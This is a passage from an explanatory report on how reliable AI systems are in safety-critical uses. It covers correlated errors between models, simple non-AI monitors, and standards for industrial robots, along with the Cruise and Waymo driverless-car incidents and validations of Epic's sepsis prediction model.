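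Different AI models may share more causes of error than the students did, because developers often use similar data and designs. Nagao and Machida (2026) report the measurements closest to the robot's task in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*. They tested object detectors on images from a driving simulator and counted both missed objects and false alarms as errors.

| Set-up | Objects on which every channel erred |
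|---|---|
| One detector, one camera | 19.4% |
| Same detector, two cameras | 15.5% |
| Two different detectors, one camera | 9.6% |
| Same detector, five cameras | 9.7% |
| Five different detectors, one camera | 4.4% |

Two independent channels that each erred on 19.4% of objects would both err on only 3.8%. Changing the model reduced shared errors more than adding a camera 30 centimetres away. Pairs of detectors from the YOLO family shared errors on about 15% of objects, compared with 7% for the best pair of unrelated designs.

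Asking the same model twice is a poor way to detect errors. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), a vision model called a second time repeated 64% to 83% of the errors it had made when clicking on objects. A different model detected errors better, but by at most 1.5 percentage points in direct comparisons.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. A builder who picks the two most accurate models so that one can check the other could therefore end up with a less independent pair.

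Voting among many models does not necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that many models shared.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how much shared errors reduce the benefit of using several models. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli estimated the number of effectively independent votes as *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *k* is the number of models and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2 votes.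 People often disagree about these items, so a person detector might do better.

Correlations between pairs of channels can also understate the risk that a larger group will fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 language models in a test failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%. A calculation based on correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems, but the result suggests that testers should count how often all channels fail together rather than estimate it from pairs.

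*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives an exact formula for the probability that two channels err together. If both have the same error rate *p*, the probability is *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*), where *r* is the correlation between their errors. At low error rates, *r* plays almost the same role as β. In one of the paper's comparisons, the average correlation was 0.36 for language models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. If those correlations applied to two channels that each miss one person in 1,000, both channels would miss about one person in 2,800 at the higher correlation and one in 3,800 at the lower.

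Those figures are unsuitable for certifying a robot because they come from language tasks with much higher error rates, and rare errors may overlap more or less than common ones. But they are a good reason to measure β for two learned models rather than assume it is 10%.

Gorbett and colleagues also tested a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They presented models with a claim and its opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. For the robot, engineers would check separately whether the model accepts that the cell is empty and that somebody is in it. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, these contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. If these figures were diagnostic coverage, 30% would earn no credit and 78% would count as low. The remaining errors were consistent, as they would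 be if the robot's model wrongly accepted that the cell is empty and rejected the claim that somebody is in it.

### Simple monitors, different sensors and restricted areas

Engineers have several ways to avoid relying on a learned model alone. The simplest is a monitor that contains no AI. For example, a light curtain across the entrance can cut power to the arm when somebody breaks a beam, regardless of the model's output.

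The advantage of this design does not depend on the two channels failing independently, because they can never both fail more often than the better one fails alone. If the light curtain misses one person in 100,000, the pair misses at most one in 100,000, even if the model misses everyone the curtain misses. Engineers can test the curtain by the usual methods without having to claim any reliability for the model.

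The drawback is that a light curtain also stops the robot for a trolley, and the factory may have bought a vision system to avoid such stops. If the model can override the curtain when it detects "only a trolley", its mistakes become dangerous again, and the robot is no longer guaranteed to stop when a person crosses the curtain. A compromise is to let the model slow the arm early when it detects someone approaching, while the curtain can still stop the arm whatever the model detects.

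Another option is to combine sensors that work on different physical principles. Glare can blind a camera but does not affect a pressure-sensitive mat, which detects a worker whether they are standing or kneeling. This should reduce β, though both sensors may still depend on the same power supply or controller. Testers can look for the remaining shared failures by introducing glare, steam, dust and power dips, and counting the entries that both sensors miss. If one learned model interprets all the sensor data, that model is also a common cause of failure.

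A factory can also restrict the operating area. A fence with one entrance, fixed lighting and a rule that workers wear bright vests reduce the variety of images the model must handle and make realistic trials easier to design. These restrictions work only if somebody enforces them; a cleaner may, for example, come in at night without a vest. The robot should therefore check the conditions it can measure, such as the light level, and stop when they are outside the tested range.

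Of these measures, the simple monitor provides the strongest evidence, because engineers can establish its failure rate without understanding the model. It is less useful where no simple device can recognise the danger. A light curtain can detect that something has entered a robot's work cell, but it could not identify which tissue a surgical robot should avoid.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

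ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, is the main international document on the subject. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to develop safety functions. The robot's vision model is an example of the first, and the light curtain is an example of the second.

The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no known set of methods is sufficient for Class III. A learned person detector would probably be in Class II at best. The report is a useful guide to the questions an engineer should ask, but it imposes no requirements and sets no acceptable error rate.

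The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to go further, with parts for requirements, guidance and examples. As a technical specification, it can contain requirements that a manufacturer chooses to follow or a customer writes into a contract. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed the series as under development in July 2026. It also listed a draft European standard on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision, which could help engineers test the robot's model. In the meantime, manufacturers can use IEC 61508 and the machinery standards for the rest of the system, but they have to justify their own method for the model.

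### AI requirements move into the Machinery Regulation

The EU law covering the robot will also change on 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that could have come under both this regulation and the AI Act.

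To avoid the overlap, the European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I in July 2026. The AI Act still determines whether the vision system is high-risk, but the resulting duties will come from the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must add them to that regulation's Annex III, which contains its health and safety requirements and is separate from the AI Act's Annex III, which lists high-risk uses.

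The Commission will do this through delegated acts, detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by a law. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, human oversight and robustness, and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block a delegated act by objecting within two months, or four if either extends the period.

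A robot sold in 2027 will therefore have to meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements, but not yet the additional ones for high-risk AI. Once the AI requirements apply, manufacturers can rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act until equivalent machinery standards appear. This will help only if the AI standards exist by then, and the one on robustness is still missing.

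EUROGIP notes that the effect of the change will depend on what the delegated acts contain. Machinery engineers are used to numerical limits, so the Commission could ask for measured miss rates, joint failures and test conditions. If it only carries over the AI Act's general wording, manufacturers will have to meet a failure rate for the switches that stop the arm, but will have no agreed limit on how often the model may fail to detect a person.

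## Driverless cars: when the safe stop or the back-up fails

A factory robot is safe once its arm stops, but a car that stops in a traffic lane can block an ambulance, and one that moves out of the way can hit somebody. Regulators of driverless cars therefore rely on a safe state, known as the minimal risk condition, and on people who help the car remotely. Both have failed in San Francisco. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged an injured woman along the street while pulling over to reach its safe state. In December 2025 a power cut caused more requests for help than the remote staff of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, could answer promptly.

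### Safe stops, remote help and approved conditions

*Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of the California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules, defines a minimal risk condition as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the safety engineer Philip Koopman points out that the name is misleading, because the condition only has to reduce the risk, not minimise it.

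How a car reaches this condition depends on what still works. Cruise had a scale of five "degraded states", which appears in its filing to California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). The filing also contains an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, both of which the company commissioned.

| State | Condition of the car | Response |
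|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor fault, full driving ability | Finish the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and return for repair |
| 3 | Fault that puts driving ability at risk | Pull over and park |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually to a stop, away from places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

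This is a detailed form of capability control on error, in which the car stops sooner the less it is able to do. The scale ranks faults in the car, but a car with no faults can still misinterpret what is happening on the street.

Remote assistance is the back-up for that problem. Under California's definitions, a remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal, while a remote driver brakes and steers in real time. Cruise and Waymo used remote assistance in the incidents described here, so software in the car was still driving. The help is useful only if the car requests it at the right moment and waits for the answer.

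Regulators also restrict cars to their operational design domain, the conditions for which the manufacturer designed them, such as particular roads, hours and weather. The domain sets specific limits on the environment of use, which is otherwise a vague risk factor. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers to certify that their cars cannot drive autonomously outside it. Engineers can test a geographical boundary by driving up to it, but conditions that change during a trip, such as rain that becomes too heavy, are harder to test. A car outside its domain is supposed to reach a minimal risk condition, which works well for one car in a sudden downpour but less well for hundreds of cars at once.

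### Cruise: a stop that became a pull-over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

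Exponent reconstructed what followed from the car's data:

| Seconds before (−) or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps into the crossing as the Cruise car accelerates towards it |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane when the car is about 6.5 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The software orders the car to brake and steer |
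| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over with her underneath |
| 5.8 | A check on the wheels triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 6 metres from where it first stopped |

The software had tracked the woman correctly for more than half a minute before the Nissan hit her. It calculated whether she or the Nissan would enter the driverless car's path, but not whether the Nissan would hit her. After that collision it tracked her only intermittently, and it last classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before the driverless car hit her. The car braked because the software detected an unidentified object in the road.

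The car dragged the woman because its software misjudged her position. To work out which side of the car had hit something, the collision detector used the object's last known location. The woman was so close to the car that its lidar (laser sensors) could detect only a raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the detector recorded a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a manoeuvre to get the car out of traffic. The software also failed to recognise her as a person, but this did not cause the dragging, because after a collision it treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person.

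Even then, the car should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the car's map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software calculated that the car still had to pull over. The car dragged the woman at up to 7.7 mph. Koopman writes that this undoubtedly made her injuries much worse.

The woman's feet and lower legs were visible to one of the cameras throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped only because her body resisted its movement and made one wheel turn differently from the others. A check on the wheels detected this difference and triggered a degraded state. Without that check, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

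Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds and could see and hear what was happening, but this was too late because the car had paused for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. Koopman suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have influenced this design. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that waiting for remote confirmation, or keeping a safety driver in the car, could have prevented the dragging.

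It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her at all. Exponent concluded that it might still have hit her even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have been early enough. The Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before that point, so software that braked for a crash in the next lane would have had time. Exponent also found that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her, but the industry often advertises superhuman reactions, which is a higher standard. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) pointed out that outsiders cannot fully check the analysis because it is heavily redacted.

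### Disclosure and recall

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the time the company briefed regulators on 3 October. Cruise played, or tried to play, the full video at these meetings, but did not mention the dragging to the DMV or to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. Poor internet connections probably prevented some officials from seeing the video clearly. Journalists saw only a clip that left out the dragging, and Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted it.

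The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards the regulators. The firm was working for Cruise and did not interview the regulators, so its finding on intent is weaker than its account of who knew what.

Cruise kept its fleet running for 22 days with a post-crash response that it knew had dragged somebody, until the DMV suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. On 2 November Cruise told NHTSA about the dragging in writing and announced a recall. Vehicle Safety Recalls' *NHTSA Recall #23E086000* lists 950 vehicles and gives a software update as the remedy. In a statement published by Autonomous Vehicle International, Cruise said the old software could make a car pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

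### A test for the seconds after a crash

The following requirement would have caught the fault:

> After contact with anything other than a vehicle, the car shall stop and stay still until a remote assistant has checked live video from every side and found no sign of a person under or against it. Testers shall run 300 trials in which a dummy ends up in front of, beside or under the car. In half of the trials, they shall put errors in the map's lane edges. In every trial, the car shall move no more than 10 centimetres after stopping.

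Testers would probably not have staged this exact crash before deployment. According to Koopman, Cruise staff described the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". But the requirement does not depend on how the person ended up under the car. This also happens in ordinary collisions, so a simple list of where a person might be after a collision would include it.

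Testers could more easily have missed the map error. On a track with an accurate map, the software would have detected that the car was already in the outermost lane, and the car would probably have passed the test by staying still. The trials therefore need deliberate errors, just as tests of a robot's camera need deliberate faults.

The main objection is that a waiting car blocks the road, perhaps with an ambulance behind it. It would also have to wait even after hitting a traffic cone. The delay seems acceptable if an assistant can release the car within a minute, but waiting makes the remote staff more important, and Waymo's experience shows that they may not be available.

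### Waymo: too many requests at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, as Mijares Torres reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (2025).

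Waymo explained the problem three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The outage caused a spike in these requests, which led to a backlog and slow answers that in some cases added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, ordered its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves.

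No regulator appears to have published its own account of the event. Waymo's account omits how many requests the cars sent, how long they waited and how many blocked a lane, so it supports the general explanation but does not show how badly the back-up performed.

### Was it a common-cause failure?

The back-up was arguably slow but still working. Waymo mentions no loss of contact between the cars and the remote staff, and the cars handled thousands of dark traffic signals.

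However, the same power cut caused many cars to need confirmation and delayed the replies. A car that will not proceed without confirmation, and cannot get it in time, has lost both its own decision-making and its back-up. This fits the definition of a common-cause failure, although the cause was overload and not a shared part. An engineer who studied only one car and one assistant would not find the problem.

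Such a system can overload quickly. Suppose 800 cars share ten remote assistants, who each take 30 seconds to handle a request and so can together answer 20 a minute. Normally each car sends a request every two hours, so the fleet sends about seven a minute and the assistants are busy a third of the time.

In a blackout, each car sends a request after every ten minutes of driving. The queue grows until only 200 cars are moving, because they produce 20 requests a minute, which is as many as the ten assistants can answer. The other 600 stand still, each waiting about half an hour for an answer. Doubling the staff would still leave 400 cars waiting ten minutes each. If each car sent only one request per 40 minutes of driving, the original ten assistants could roughly keep up.

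The situation on real streets can be worse than in this calculation. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to release particular cars first. Even after staff answer a car's request, it cannot move if the car blocking it is still waiting.

Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It said it was giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", and that it would improve its emergency procedures and training for first responders. The calculation suggests that reducing requests is more effective than hiring alone. But sending fewer requests also means that humans check fewer of the cars' decisions. The whole fleet shares the outage information, so an error in it could make many cars overconfident at once.

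### A test for a city without power

A requirement for this incident has to apply to the fleet and its staff together:

> When traffic lights are out across a third of the service area and the whole fleet is on the road, remote staff shall answer 99% of the cars' requests within 30 seconds, and no car shall wait in a traffic lane for more than two minutes. The company shall test this for four hours at a time, with the usual number of staff for that time of day, and shall repeat the test each time its fleet grows by 25%.

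A simulator could send the requests to real staff, who would answer them as usual, so nobody would have to switch off a city's traffic lights.

Waymo had designed its cars to cope with dark traffic signals, so a test before deployment would probably have included one, and a single car would have passed. The whole fleet might also have passed a test at launch. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks during its early deployment and that they worked in smaller outages. The weakness became serious as the fleet grew, so the requirement includes repeat tests.

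The operational design domain would not have revealed the problem if it described conditions only for each car. "Can cross a junction with dark signals" describes one car at one junction. Whether the service can cope with hundreds of such junctions depends on how many cars and assistants it has, and these numbers are not road conditions.

The Cruise requirement would make this overload slightly worse, because cars would also need an answer after a collision. Those requests would need a separate queue with staff always in reserve, since otherwise a car with someone underneath it could wait behind hundreds of routine questions about traffic lights.

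### What the rules required in late 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is UN Regulation No. 185 in documents collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. UN vehicle regulations usually take effect some months after adoption, and countries can choose whether to apply them. A parallel text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), calls for virtual, track and road tests, a safety management system and reporting after deployment.

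Both texts centre on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft of the parallel text set no single performance figure. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts relied less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service (session report, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs).

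A safety case can cover hazards that a fixed list of tests would probably miss, such as a pedestrian whom another car throws into the lane. But the manufacturer decides which hazards to discuss. If Cruise's staff had written a safety case before the crash, they might have dismissed this hazard as unrealistic there too. Much therefore depends on how thoroughly the reviewer questions the manufacturer's choice of hazards.

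The US federal government does not require a safety case. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), NHTSA has encouraged voluntary safety self-assessments for nearly a decade but does not approve or comment on them, and companies tend to submit general descriptions. Driverless cars must still meet the federal vehicle safety standards. Manufacturers must also report defects and, under an order now in its third version, crashes. The federal system can therefore detect a failure and lead to a recall only after the failure has happened on the road, and only if the reports are complete.

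California went further on 28 April 2026, when it made a safety case compulsory. The case must cover 14 areas, and the DMV can bring in outside experts to review it. The DMV can permit deployment only if it is satisfied that the system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury or "exacerbating injury", which is what happened in the Cruise crash. Covington points out that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk".

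The new rules do contain some figures, several of which appear in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026):

| Subject | Figure | What the figure does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Test driving, for most light vehicles | 50,000 miles with a test driver, then 50,000 without | How well the car must drive |
| Calls from emergency services | Response within 30 seconds | Requests from the cars themselves |
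| Emergency zones | Company must order its cars out within two minutes | How soon the cars must be gone |
| Police notices of traffic violations | Response within 72 hours | How many violations are too many |
| Data recorder | Sensor data for the 30 seconds before a collision | The seconds after it, when Cruise's car dragged the woman |

The emergency response provisions have applied since 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026). Other parts are taking effect in stages. The rules may not last in their present form, because the Teamsters union in California has vowed to challenge them in court and some state and federal politicians have promised to overturn them.

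The mileage figures are weak evidence about rare events. Cruise described the October crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. If such injuries happen once in five million miles, a car has a 2% chance of causing one in the 100,000 test miles that California requires.

A safety case must explain what triggers a request for remote assistance, how quickly staff respond, and the average and maximum delay in the connection. This would be a good place for a reviewer to ask about a power cut. But the definition sets no limit for any of these times, and manufacturers may choose whether to include the expected fleet size. The section on what happens after a crash covers communication, support for the people involved and data collection, but not whether the car may move.

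Reporting has a similar gap. Manufacturers must report "vehicle immobilizations", in which a car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that waits 20 minutes for an assistant's confirmation and then drives off by itself does not appear to count. Many of the delays in the San Francisco power cut could therefore be missing from the statistics if they happened again. A better definition would include any stop in a traffic lane lasting more than, say, two minutes.

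The DMV can now respond to a problem without suspending a company's whole service. It can limit the company's fleet size, area or speed, or the weather in which its cars drive. A limit on fleet size would directly help overloaded remote staff, because it would cap the number of cars they have to handle.

### Are crash rates a better measure?

Companies often answer criticism of a single incident by pointing to their overall record. Cruise's chief executive justified keeping the fleet on the road by calling the October crash an "extremely rare event" and citing the company's safety record. Waymo ended its account of the power cut by citing its "100M+ miles" of fully autonomous driving and a record of improving road safety.

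The argument is worth taking seriously because a crash rate includes failures that no tester imagined and allows a comparison with the human drivers whom the cars replace. In the Cruise case, a human driver hit the woman first and fled. A regulator who bans a system after one terrible crash could cause more deaths if people then drive themselves and crash more often.

Minor crashes are common enough for 100 million miles of driving to support a useful comparison with human drivers, provided that those drivers used similar streets at similar speeds. Deaths are much rarer, with human drivers in the United States causing roughly one per 80 million miles. A driverless fleet that was exactly as dangerous would still have a 29% chance of driving 100 million miles without killing anybody. A fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was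 no more dangerous than human drivers, and its software would change many times over that distance.

Waymo's post gives the mileage but no crash rate, so readers cannot use it to make either comparison. The companies also supply the underlying reports, and Cruise's first two reports to NHTSA omitted the most serious part of its crash.

Another limitation of crash rates is that they record only collisions. Koopman notes that the Cruise car more than doubled its speed while the woman was walking through its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to take due care and slow down for a pedestrian in a crossing. If the Nissan had stopped, the Cruise car would have driven past her and no crash statistic would have recorded the risk. Crash rates would also show little about the effects of a power cut, since a stationary car may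 block traffic without hitting anyone.

Once a fleet has driven far enough, a regulator can use its crash rates to decide whether it should stay on the road. But crash rates cannot replace a test of what the car does when a person is underneath it, because the company needs to know this before the first such crash.

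## Hospital AI: changed conditions of use and clinicians as error detectors

Unlike a driverless car, which can request help from remote staff, hospital software usually doesn't signal that it needs help, so the doctor or nurse who reads its output has to notice errors unaided. Medical regulators take some account of this when they grade software, but the software's accuracy and the staff's ability to catch its errors can both vary between wards.

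### How regulators grade medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, published a grid for grading medical software in 2014. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) covers software that has a medical purpose of its own and is not part of a hardware device. The grid combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the weight of the output in the decision:

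| What the output does | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs clinical management | I | I | II |
| Drives clinical management | I | II | III |
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

Category IV has the highest impact. A condition is critical if accurate or prompt action is vital to avoid death or long-term disability. Output drives clinical management if it guides the next test or treatment, and informs management if it triggers no near-term action. For example, software that analyses brain scans to choose a treatment for acute stroke is in Category IV. A program that calculates a diabetic's insulin dose before a meal is in Category II, and one that stores old blood pressure readings is in Category I.

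By these definitions, a sepsis alert would be in Category III because it identifies early signs of a critical condition. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages organs and can kill within days.

The grid takes no account of accuracy. IMDRF lists the user's ability to detect a wrong output among the things that affect patient safety, but does not make it a separate factor in the grid. That ability is instead part of the definitions, where a condition is "serious" rather than "critical" partly because the user normally has time to notice a bad recommendation. IMDRF treats a serious condition as critical if lay people use the software without a specialist's support. A lower category therefore partly assumes that a trained person with enough time will catch the errors.

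IMDRF's later *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) pays more attention to the environment. It treats two identical products as different devices if their makers intend them for different users or settings. It also notes that experts do not agree on how to estimate the probability of software failure, and suggests setting it to 1. Assessors would then ask what happens to the patient when the software is wrong, without first estimating how often it is wrong. This is a sensible way to classify software, but it can put a reliable model and an unreliable one in the same category.

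Neither document is a legal classification. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is generally in Class IIa. It is in Class IIb if the resulting decisions could seriously worsen a person's health or lead to surgery, and in Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Devices in these classes need approval from an independent body, so they generally count as high-risk under the AI Act, as the lawyer Nils Lölfing explains in Eglovitch's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (2026).

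The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) summarises the grid on its website, in *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device*, but US law has its own three device classes. Most AI devices are in Class II, the middle one. They usually reach the market after the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies patient record software to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that calculates a sepsis score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

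Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. The AUC was only 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. Its sensitivity, the share of cases it caught, was 33%.

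Only about 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had already started treating many of the patients who had it. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays it flagged.

Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement was over which cases and scores to count. Epic had identified sepsis cases from hospital bills and dated their onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*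 that Epic's model essentially predicted sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians".

If a hospital regards a sepsis alert as a back-up for its doctors, it matters whether the alert depends on what those doctors have already done. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 adults, in which the model appeared accurate on predictions made after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. By then, clinicians already suspected it. The model's first version also used antibiotics as an input. If doctors overlooked a case, they ordered no antibiotics, and that version had one less sign of sepsis to use. The doctors' oversight acts as a common-cause failure because it also makes the alert less likely.

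### The same model in other conditions

The conditions in which software is used can change even when it stays in the same hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported too many of them. One possible cause is that COVID-19 patients resembled sepsis patients in the data. But even accurate alerts can be too many for a short-staffed hospital to handle.

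The model's accuracy also differed between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports on more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish in very sick people. The alert would therefore be less accurate at hospitals with many such patients, which have the most to gain from a good one.

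In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction tool, which uses a new type of model and an internationally agreed definition of sepsis, and can be trained on a hospital's own records. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had first trained the model on its own patients.

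| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

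The new version did better than the old one at every site, and it remained fairly accurate before clinicians had recognised the sepsis (AUC 0.80 to 0.90). But the hospitals' thresholds differ so much that one could not safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, its model would have caught fewer than 60% of cases. Without a blood count, the model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour (last row), so it is less useful in hospitals where blood tests take longer.

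Accuracy also varies within a hospital. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports on a locally trained second version of the model, which was run on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham without showing staff the scores. For predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The overall AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 depending on which of three accepted definitions of sepsis was used.

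One reason may be that the signs of sepsis stand out less in intensive care. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found, within one hospital, that 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant link to sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. (Some of that gap could simply reflect different numbers of patients.)

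The number of false alarms per correct alarm depends on how common sepsis is, even if accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 12% of other patients. It produces about three false alarms for each correct one in a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis, and about 20 where 1% do.

A model's measured accuracy can depend as much on the method of analysis as on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. The model's AUC was 0.86 when the analysis used only each patient's highest score (for sepsis cases, the highest in the eight hours before onset), but 0.62 when it judged the predictions hour by hour, as a nurse experiences them. In the hour-by-hour analysis, there were 24 false alerts for every true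 one.

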